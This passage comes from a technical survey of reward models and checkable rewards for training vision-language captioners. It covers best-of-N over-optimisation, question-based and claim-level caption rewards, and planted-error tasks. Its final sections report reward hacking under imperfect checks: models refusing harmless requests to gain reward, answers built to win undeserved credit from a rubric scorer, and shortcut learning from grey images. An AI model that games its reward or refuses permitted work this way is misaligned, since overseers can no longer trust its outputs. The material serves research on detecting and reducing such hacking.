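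The 5.1-point figure comes from a head trained on pairs from the same pools of candidates as the test, so it had already learned from some of the captions it later ranked. The second-to-last row is a cleaner test because training included no pairs from set B. The improvement on set B was then 4.1 points, compared with 6.3 when those pairs were included. Set B also consists of MSCOCO photographs, so this result doesn't show that the head would work on other kinds of image.

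CHAIR supplied both the training labels and the measure of success, so the result shows that the head learned to avoid mentioning MSCOCO objects that aren't in the picture. It doesn't show that the captions got colours and positions right or still covered as much of the picture. Yueying Li and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a test that doesn't depend on CHAIR.

A reward model can also get better at selecting answers without losing benchmark accuracy. On the reasoning task of Multimodal RewardBench 2, the new head scored 53.9% and the old one 53.3%, practically the same, although the paper's abstract states that the new head scores lower on every reward benchmark. On a 4-billion-parameter VLM, a head trained first on edited captions and then on 2,400 verified pairs scored 69.0% on VL-RewardBench, slightly more than the 68.0% it had before.

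It is also unclear whether the method that is better at selecting answers yields better training data. The team trained the 2-billion-parameter base model with DPO on pairs chosen in different ways. The share of captions with a wrong object fell from 44.6% to 41.4% with verified pairs, 41.2% with random pairs and 39.0% with pairs picked by the head trained on edited captions. But training on that head's pairs also made the captions 7% shorter. Verified pairs did best on the share of mentioned objects that were wrong (CHAIR-i), which fell from 8.3% to 7.3%.

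The findings of Lei Li, Wei and colleagues are compatible with those of Yueying Li and colleagues. Lei Li, Wei and colleagues found a strong correlation among generative judges of very different ability choosing answers to exam questions. Yueying Li and colleagues compared small scoring heads with similar accuracy and found no strong correlation, which matters most for captions. No experiment here covers large discriminative reward models choosing among captions, the case closest to guided decoding. A developer can settle the question for a particular base model by sampling captions from it, having people mark the errors, and checking which reward model picks the better captions. Yueying Li and colleagues recommend such a test, which needs far fewer labels than training a reward model.

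### When more candidates make the choice worse

A reward model that chooses well from 16 candidates may choose badly from 1,000. Suppose 1% of a base model's captions contain a phrase that the reward model overrates so much that it always chooses a caption with that phrase if there is one. The chance that it chooses such a caption is $1-0.99^{30}$, or 26%, with 30 candidates and 63% with 100. Beyond some point, choosing from more candidates raises the chosen answer's score but lowers its quality, which is called *over-optimisation*.

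The Kullback-Leibler divergence again measures how hard best-of-N selects, and its formula follows from the ranks alone. Let $u$ be the share of the base model's answers that score lower than a given answer. For a random sample, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of $N$ samples has the density $Nu^{N-1}$, so selection makes an answer of rank $u$ that many times as likely as before. The divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio:

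$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\log\big(Nu^{N-1}\big)\,du=\log N+(N-1)\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\log u\,du$$

The last integral equals $-1/N$, which gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

The divergence is smaller if some answers have equal scores, so the formula is an upper bound in general. This bound grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for 16 candidates to 2.43 for 30 and 5.91 for 1,000.

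Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied over-optimisation systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using text-only models. A large reward model played the part of the human judges, and smaller ones learned from its labels. As the team selected harder by a small model's score, the large model's score first rose and then fell. For best-of-N, the curve was close to

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

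where $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ how quickly the errors catch up. With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.3$, the true gain is 0.61 with 4 candidates, peaks at 0.83 with about 43, and is back down to 0.66 with 1,000.

There is less evidence for images. In MRGD, using the hallucination reward to choose from 30 candidates per sentence instead of 10 further reduced the share of wrong objects, so by that measure its benefit hadn't yet peaked. But with the ordinary reward models of Zichao Li and colleagues, choosing from 64 answers sometimes gave worse results than not choosing.

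Yueying Li and colleagues describe a different problem in their caption results, a failure that occurs earlier than over-optimisation. Their heads trained on edited captions did no better than a random pick from 16, so there was no initial gain to lose. Using fewer candidates can reduce over-optimisation, but it can't fix a score that doesn't track the errors. To tell the two problems apart, a developer can have people rate the chosen captions at several pool sizes, such as 4, 16 and 64. A smaller pool is the better choice if quality rises and then falls, but the reward model needs different training pairs if quality never rises.

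## Can open-ended answers be made checkable after all?

A caption can't be checked against a single right answer because a photograph has many correct descriptions. Several teams have instead tried checking something that has a right answer, such as what another model can learn from the caption, where a planted error is, or whether a particular claim is true. Nearly all these checks still rely on trained models, usually to write the questions or criteria and often to apply them.

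### Quizzing a model that can't see the picture

CapRL, the image-only predecessor of *CapRL++*, dates from September 2025 and scores a caption by how useful it is to a model without the picture. A VLM writes the caption. A text-only language model then receives the caption and answers multiple-choice questions about the image. The reward is the share of correct answers:

$$R(c)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}\big[M(c,q_k)=a_k\big]$$

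Here $c$ is the caption, $M$ is the answering model, $q_k$ is one of $N$ questions drawn from the image's list, and $a_k$ is its correct option. The software shuffles the options every time because language models tend to favour certain positions. The final check is exact because it only compares the option $M$ chose with $a_k$. GRPO then uses the reward in the usual way.

The answer key, however, comes from VLMs. Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote the questions and answers, and the 3-billion-parameter version filtered them. A question was kept only if the smaller model gave the expected answer with the image and a different one without it. This removes many questions that can be answered from general knowledge, but an error that both VLMs make stays in the key.

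*CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same procedure to evaluate captions instead of training on them. It adds the option "Cannot answer from the caption" to all but yes/no questions. Choosing this option scores $1/K+0.05$, where $K$ is the number of other options, or 0.30 when there are four other options.

Suppose a VLM describes the earlier kitchen photograph as "A person stands at a table with a red cup, a bowl and a fork, and a cat sleeps on the chair." The cup is red, but the utensil is a knife and there is no cat. The table shows how this caption scores on four invented questions with four options each, assuming that CapRL's answering model guesses when the caption doesn't help.

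| Question | Correct answer | Answer from the caption | CapRL | CaptionQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is the cup? | red | red | 1 | 1 |
| Where is the person? | at the table | at the table | 1 | 1 |
| Which utensil is on the table? | knife | fork | 0 | 0 |
| What stands next to the oven? | refrigerator | none | 0.25 on average | 0.30 |
| Average | | | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Changing "fork" to "knife" would raise the scores to 0.81 and 0.83. Deleting the cat would not affect the scores, because no question is about animals. The VLM could also add a dog, a clock and a vase of flowers without lowering the scores, as long as the additions didn't cause the answering model to make mistakes.

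The reward can encourage guessing even when a question covers the detail. Suppose the VLM is 40% sure that the utensil is a fork, and naming the wrong utensil always leads to a wrong answer. Naming the fork then earns 0.40 on average on that question, while leaving the utensil out earns 0.25 in CapRL and 0.30 under CaptionQA's rule. To get the VLM to mention only details it is at least 70% sure of, a developer would have to raise the reward for "cannot answer" to 0.70, and this would still not affect details that no question covers, such as the cat.

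CapRL nevertheless produced much more informative captions. The main test again had a text-only model answer questions from captions, using 11 benchmarks, many of them about charts, documents and mathematics. CapRL training raised the average for Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 39.9% to 48.3%, matching the 72-billion-parameter version. Training with the small judges mentioned earlier, which favoured captions that were too short or too long, gave worse results. With UnifiedReward as the judge, the average fell to 38.4%, and the captions shrank until they contained only ":description". With Qwen2.5-VL-3B as the judge, the average rose only to 42.5%.

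That test is close to the training reward, so CapRL should do well on it. Stronger evidence comes from using the captions as training data for other VLMs. When CapRL's captions replaced the originals in two existing sets of about a million images each, VLMs trained on those sets averaged 58.7% and 59.9% on 12 benchmarks, compared with 56.7% and 57.1% with the original captions.

Training needs surprisingly few questions per image. With 20,000 training images, one question per image raised the average on five benchmarks from 40.6% to 48.0%, and three questions raised it to 48.5%. The VLM doesn't receive the questions when it writes its description, so it presumably learns to describe anything a question might cover. In June 2026, *CapRL++* extended the same reward to videos.

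### What more questions can and can't catch

A longer list of questions leaves fewer details unchecked. CaptionQA has about 50 questions per image (33,027 questions about 657 images). In *CapProbe*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) divide each image into regions, including background such as sky and walls, and ask about every region, with 74 questions per image. They point out that a caption can do well on a limited set of questions and still be wrong about facts that no question covers. Their list reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a question about a region rarely mentions an object that isn't in the image.

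*CapProbe* separates how often the answering model commits to an answer (coverage) from how often those answers are right (effective accuracy). Overall accuracy is the product of the two:

| Captions by | Coverage | Effective accuracy | Overall accuracy | Tokens per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.7% | 93.3% | 68.7% | 561 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3% | 93.4% | 54.4% | 349 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.5% | 93.9% | 47.5% | 222 |
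| GPT-4o | 36.4% | 94.5% | 34.4% | 173 |

Effective accuracy ranged only from 92.7% to 94.5% across the 13 VLMs tested, so coverage almost entirely determined the ranking. The score therefore behaves much like recall. If a developer used it as a reward, the easiest way for a VLM to improve would be to write more. Length alone doesn't ensure high coverage, though. Qwen3.5-122B wrote captions almost as long as Gemini's, but its coverage was only 65.7%. Gemini may also have had an advantage because it wrote the region descriptions and some of the questions.

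CaptionQA shows that longer captions help only up to a point. When the prompt asked for a detailed description instead of a very short one, captions grew from 21 to 317 words on average and scores rose by 33.8 points. Asking for a very long description raised the average to 471 words but added less than half a point. GPT-5 scored about 98% when answering from the images and about 9 points lower when answering from its own captions. The 98% is partly due to how questions were selected, because a question entered the benchmark without human review only if GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both gave the expected answer.

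Making sure that questions are reliable takes people a long time. Three people spent 200 hours reviewing the questions for *CapProbe*'s 346 images, or about 35 minutes per image. At that rate, reviewing questions for CapRL's 75,000 training images would take over 43,000 hours, so a training set of that size has to rely mostly on VLMs.

MVRCap, a method for video captions, adds a penalty for errors. *Towards Comprehensive Video Captioning via Hierarchical Multi-Dimensional Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a reward with three parts:

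- Coverage is the share of questions that a text-only judge can answer correctly from the caption, averaged over six dimensions such as actions, the order of events and camera work. There are 205,000 questions for 5,000 videos.
- Factuality is a grade from the same judge, which compares the caption with a reference caption and looks for invented objects, wrong actions and events in the wrong order.
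- A length penalty starts at 1,024 tokens and reaches its maximum at 1,280.

The factuality grade can catch an answer that mistakes a knife for a fork if the reference mentions the knife. But the judge doesn't receive the video, so it can't distinguish an invented cat from a real one that the reference left out.

The coverage and factuality rewards both helped. On the video benchmark VDC, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 43.5% before training, 45.2% after learning from example captions and 49.7% after reinforcement learning with all three parts of the reward. The final score fell to 47.1% without coverage, 47.9% without factuality and 48.7% without the length penalty. Reinforcement learning without the example captions reached only 44.3%, so the reward helped more when the model had learned from those captions first.

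### Planting the error

ViCrit plants an error in a correct caption and rewards a VLM for finding it, so no free description has to be scored. For the kitchen photograph, the software might change "a knife" to "a fork". The VLM receives the photograph and the altered caption and has to name the wrong words. The software can check the answer exactly because it made the change itself.

Yueying Li and colleagues use damaged captions in a similar way to train a reward model, but ViCrit trains the VLM itself. The check requires a caption that was correct to begin with, but no judge or list of everything in the picture. If the original caption already contains an error and the VLM reports that one, it gets no reward even though it is right. The task also covers only errors in an existing text, so a VLM can become good at finding them and still leave out the most important object when it writes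 its own caption.

The error must also be impossible to find from the text alone. A reward model identified POVID's damaged answers 99.5% of the time without images, and a VLM could learn the same shortcut here. *Same Reward, Different Skills* shows that an exact check doesn't prevent this. When a 3-billion-parameter VLM was trained on geometry questions with every image replaced by a grey rectangle, it still achieved about half the improvement that real images brought, and a 7-billion-parameter VLM achieved 78%. Both were tested with real images, so they had partly learned how to answer such questions without learning to read the pictures.

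The same paper also gives good evidence for redesigning the task. The team drew coordinate plots and asked for values such as the x-coordinate of the lowest point, so the VLM had to find the point before reading its position. Plots came in pairs that shared a question but had different answers, so the VLM could not answer from the text alone. Training raised accuracy on new, more crowded plots from 42.5% to 87.5%. VLMs trained on grey images had gained almost nothing after 30 steps. The reward was a standard one for a correct answer in the right format, and only the questions were new. Planted errors could teach perception in the same way if the altered sentence is as plausible as the original.

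### Marking one claim at a time

A rubric divides the judgement of an answer into separate criteria. In the robust rubric rewards of Yu and colleagues, some criteria have a definite value, such as the time on a clock. For these, a language model extracts the value from the answer and a program compares it with the correct one. For the rest, the language model compares the answer with a written reference and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. In the team's data for training this model, 61% of the criteria had a definite value.

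The program must compare a value taken from the answer, not the language model's verdict on the answer. Otherwise a rubric could have the model judge whether the answer "correctly states that the man is wearing a red hat", and the result would count as verified once the program checked that the model replied "yes". To avoid other shortcuts, the team hides the correct value from the model when it extracts, and hides the image from it in both roles, because a judge that sees the image may work out the solution itself and give credit to an answer that never reached it.

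These precautions reduced undeserved credit but did not eliminate it. The team tested the scoring model on answers designed to fool it:

| Set-up | Undeserved credit, no final answer | Undeserved credit, deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| With the image | 14.1% | 18.7% |
| With the image hidden but the correct values visible | 15.7% | 22.4% |
| Without the program's check | 15.1% | 21.2% |

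The scoring model judged about 95% of the criteria correctly on ordinary answers in every set-up. Accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor measure of how easily a VLM in training could exploit a scorer.

Rubrics raised the average on 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points over checking only the final answer, depending on the training questions. The gain is modest but consistent, although the team used the same benchmarks to pick each method's best checkpoint. The benchmarks consist of questions with answers, not captions. Hiding the image would be a serious limitation for free descriptions, as it is in MVRCap.

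Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning*, do let the checker see. Their method, CuRe, splits a video caption into single claims, and a large VLM, Qwen3-VL-235B, checks each claim against the video. The same VLM then matches the supported claims with those in a caption written by Gemini 3.0 Pro. Suppose the caption makes $n$ claims, of which $s$ have support in the video and $m$ also match one of the reference's $n^*$ claims. A supported claim that isn't in the reference counts half. With $u=\min(s-m,\;n^*-m)$, the precision, recall and reward for a single category of claims are

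$$p=\frac{m+0.5\,(s-m)}{n},\qquad r=\frac{m+0.5\,u}{n^*+0.5\,u},\qquad R=0.7\,p+0.3\,r$$

The full method averages over several categories and adds a length penalty. This example leaves out the penalty. A caption makes 10 claims, of which 8 are supported, and 5 of those 8 also appear in a reference of 10 claims. The table shows what happens when the VLM adds one more claim.

| Added claim | $p$ | $r$ | $R$ |
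|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.650 | 0.565 | 0.625 |
| False | 0.591 | 0.565 | 0.583 |
| True and in the reference | 0.682 | 0.652 | 0.673 |
| True but not in the reference | 0.636 | 0.583 | 0.620 |

Unlike the questions in CapRL, this reward penalises the invented cat if the checking VLM detects that it isn't there. But a true detail that Gemini left out also lowers the reward slightly in this example, because half a point is less than the caption's average precision. Giving half credit for such details discourages padding, but it also favours captions that mention what Gemini mentions.

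On DREAM-1K, a benchmark for video descriptions, CuRe raised the precision of Qwen3-VL-30B from 33.4% to 48.2% and lowered its recall from 38.3% to 36.3%. The combined F1 score rose from 35.7% to 41.4%, slightly above Gemini 3.0 Pro's 40.9%. Before the reinforcement learning, the model was trained on about 78,000 captions written by Gemini, so not all of the gain comes from the reward.

A fixed rubric can also be too vague to distinguish between the captions a VLM currently writes. *Momentum-Coupled Rubric Adaptation for Detailed Image Captioning* (Ji, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a page with four columns of car advertisements. A caption describes two of the columns, but the judge marks the criterion as satisfied because it only requires a mention of a grid of cars.

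Their method, MoCo Rubric, writes a new rubric for each group of captions. The VLM samples 16 captions of an image. A rubric writer receives four of them, the image and some reference captions, and writes weighted criteria. A judge without the image then decides whether each of the 16 captions meets each criterion. All three roles start from the same 8-billion-parameter VLM. Only the captioner learns from the reward, while the weights $\phi$ shared by the rubric writer and the judge slowly follow the captioner's weights $\theta$:

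$$\phi \leftarrow m\,\phi+(1-m)\,\theta$$

A value of $m$ near 1 makes them follow more slowly. MoCo Rubric's captions won 72.8% of pairwise comparisons on average across five benchmarks, 2.9 points more than those of RubiCap, which uses proprietary models to write and apply its rubrics. This is a good result for an 8-billion-parameter VLM that grades its own captions. However, if the captioner can't count the columns, the rubric writer will have much the same weakness, unless the reference captions give the number.

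In another approach, from December 2025, an agent chooses among checking tools for each sample. It might use a text reader to check a street sign and an object detector to check a count of bicycles. This suits descriptions better than a single rule, but the result depends on both the agent's choice and the tool's accuracy. For example, an agent that relied on the object detector from MRGD would reject many correct claims, because that detector misses many objects.

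The table shows how much of each check is actually exact.

| Method | Source of the right answers | Model that assesses the answer | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapRL | questions by a VLM | text-only model | comparing options |
| MVRCap | questions and a reference caption | text-only model | measuring length |
| ViCrit | the original caption and the planted change | none | comparing words |
| Robust rubrics (Yu and colleagues) | rubrics by several leading models | text-only model | comparing extracted values |
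| CuRe (Gao and colleagues) | the video and a caption by Gemini | VLM with the video | counting claims |
| MoCo Rubric (Ji and colleagues) | rubrics by a VLM, with reference captions | the same VLM without the image | adding up weights |

### What a VLM in training does to an imperfect check

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that fixed rules measure a VLM's understanding incompletely. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how the problem changes as a reward checks more. Their main task consists of images with requests, some harmless and some risky. The VLM should answer the harmless ones and refuse the others. They trained Qwen3-VL models of four sizes by GRPO with three rewards:

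- R1, the outcome-only reward, checks whether the VLM refused and whether the request was labelled risky. It ignores everything else in the answer.
- R2 adds points for words that the answer shares with a reference answer.
- R3 adds points for words from a list of things visible in the image, and subtracts points for words that appear in neither the list nor the reference.

The *reward hacking rate* is the share of the trained VLM's answers that an "oracle" classifies as hacking, for example because they refuse a harmless request or ignore the question. The oracle is Qwen3-VL-235B, which receives the image, the risk label and the reference answer. The figures come from 320 test requests with clear labels:

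| Reward | 2 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: outcome only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| R2: with reference answers | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| R3: with keywords for visual evidence | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

The high rate under R1 has a simple explanation. On a risky request, refusing earns 3 points and answering loses 3. On a harmless one, answering earns 1.5 and refusing loses 1.5. If the VLM gives a request a probability $q$ of being risky, the expected advantage of refusing is

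$$6q-3(1-q)=9q-3$$

Refusing therefore gives a higher average reward than answering whenever $q$ is above one third. The training set had 234 risky requests and 415 harmless ones, so 36% were risky. A VLM that couldn't tell them apart would get more reward by refusing every request than by answering every one. The team made the reward lopsided on purpose, so 42.6% is not typical of outcome-only rewards.

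Reference answers removed much of this incentive, because a standard refusal shares few words with a helpful answer. R2 also reduced the penalties for the wrong decision, so the reference answers may not account for the whole improvement. Reinforcement learning with R2 raised the average quality of the 2-billion-parameter VLM's answers, as judged by the oracle, by 0.21 on a 10-point scale, but 40% of the answers got worse. With R1, average quality fell by 0.98.

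R3 was meant to make the VLM use the image, but it only checks which words an answer contains. "The cup is to the left of the bowl" and "The bowl is to the left of the cup" therefore always get the same score. A VLM can also earn points by listing objects without saying anything useful about them. For the 2-billion-parameter VLM, the rise from 25.5% to 27.7% is only about seven answers, which could be chance. But the keywords didn't help, and the fact that the rate rose at all four sizes makes it more likely that they did some harm.

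For questions about charts, Yao and colleagues replaced the keywords with a VLM that judged whether the image supported an answer's claims. The hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that visual evidence helps only if the verifier is reliable. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reliability, because they used the keywords and the VLM judge on different tasks.

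The VLM judge was also the same model as the oracle, Qwen3-VL-235B. A VLM that learned to satisfy the judge in training would score better in the evaluation even if it shared the judge's mistakes. The safety results avoid this problem because the oracle took no part in that training, but they still include no human check of the oracle's verdicts. People would have to mark a sample of the answers to show how much of the measured hacking and improvement is real.
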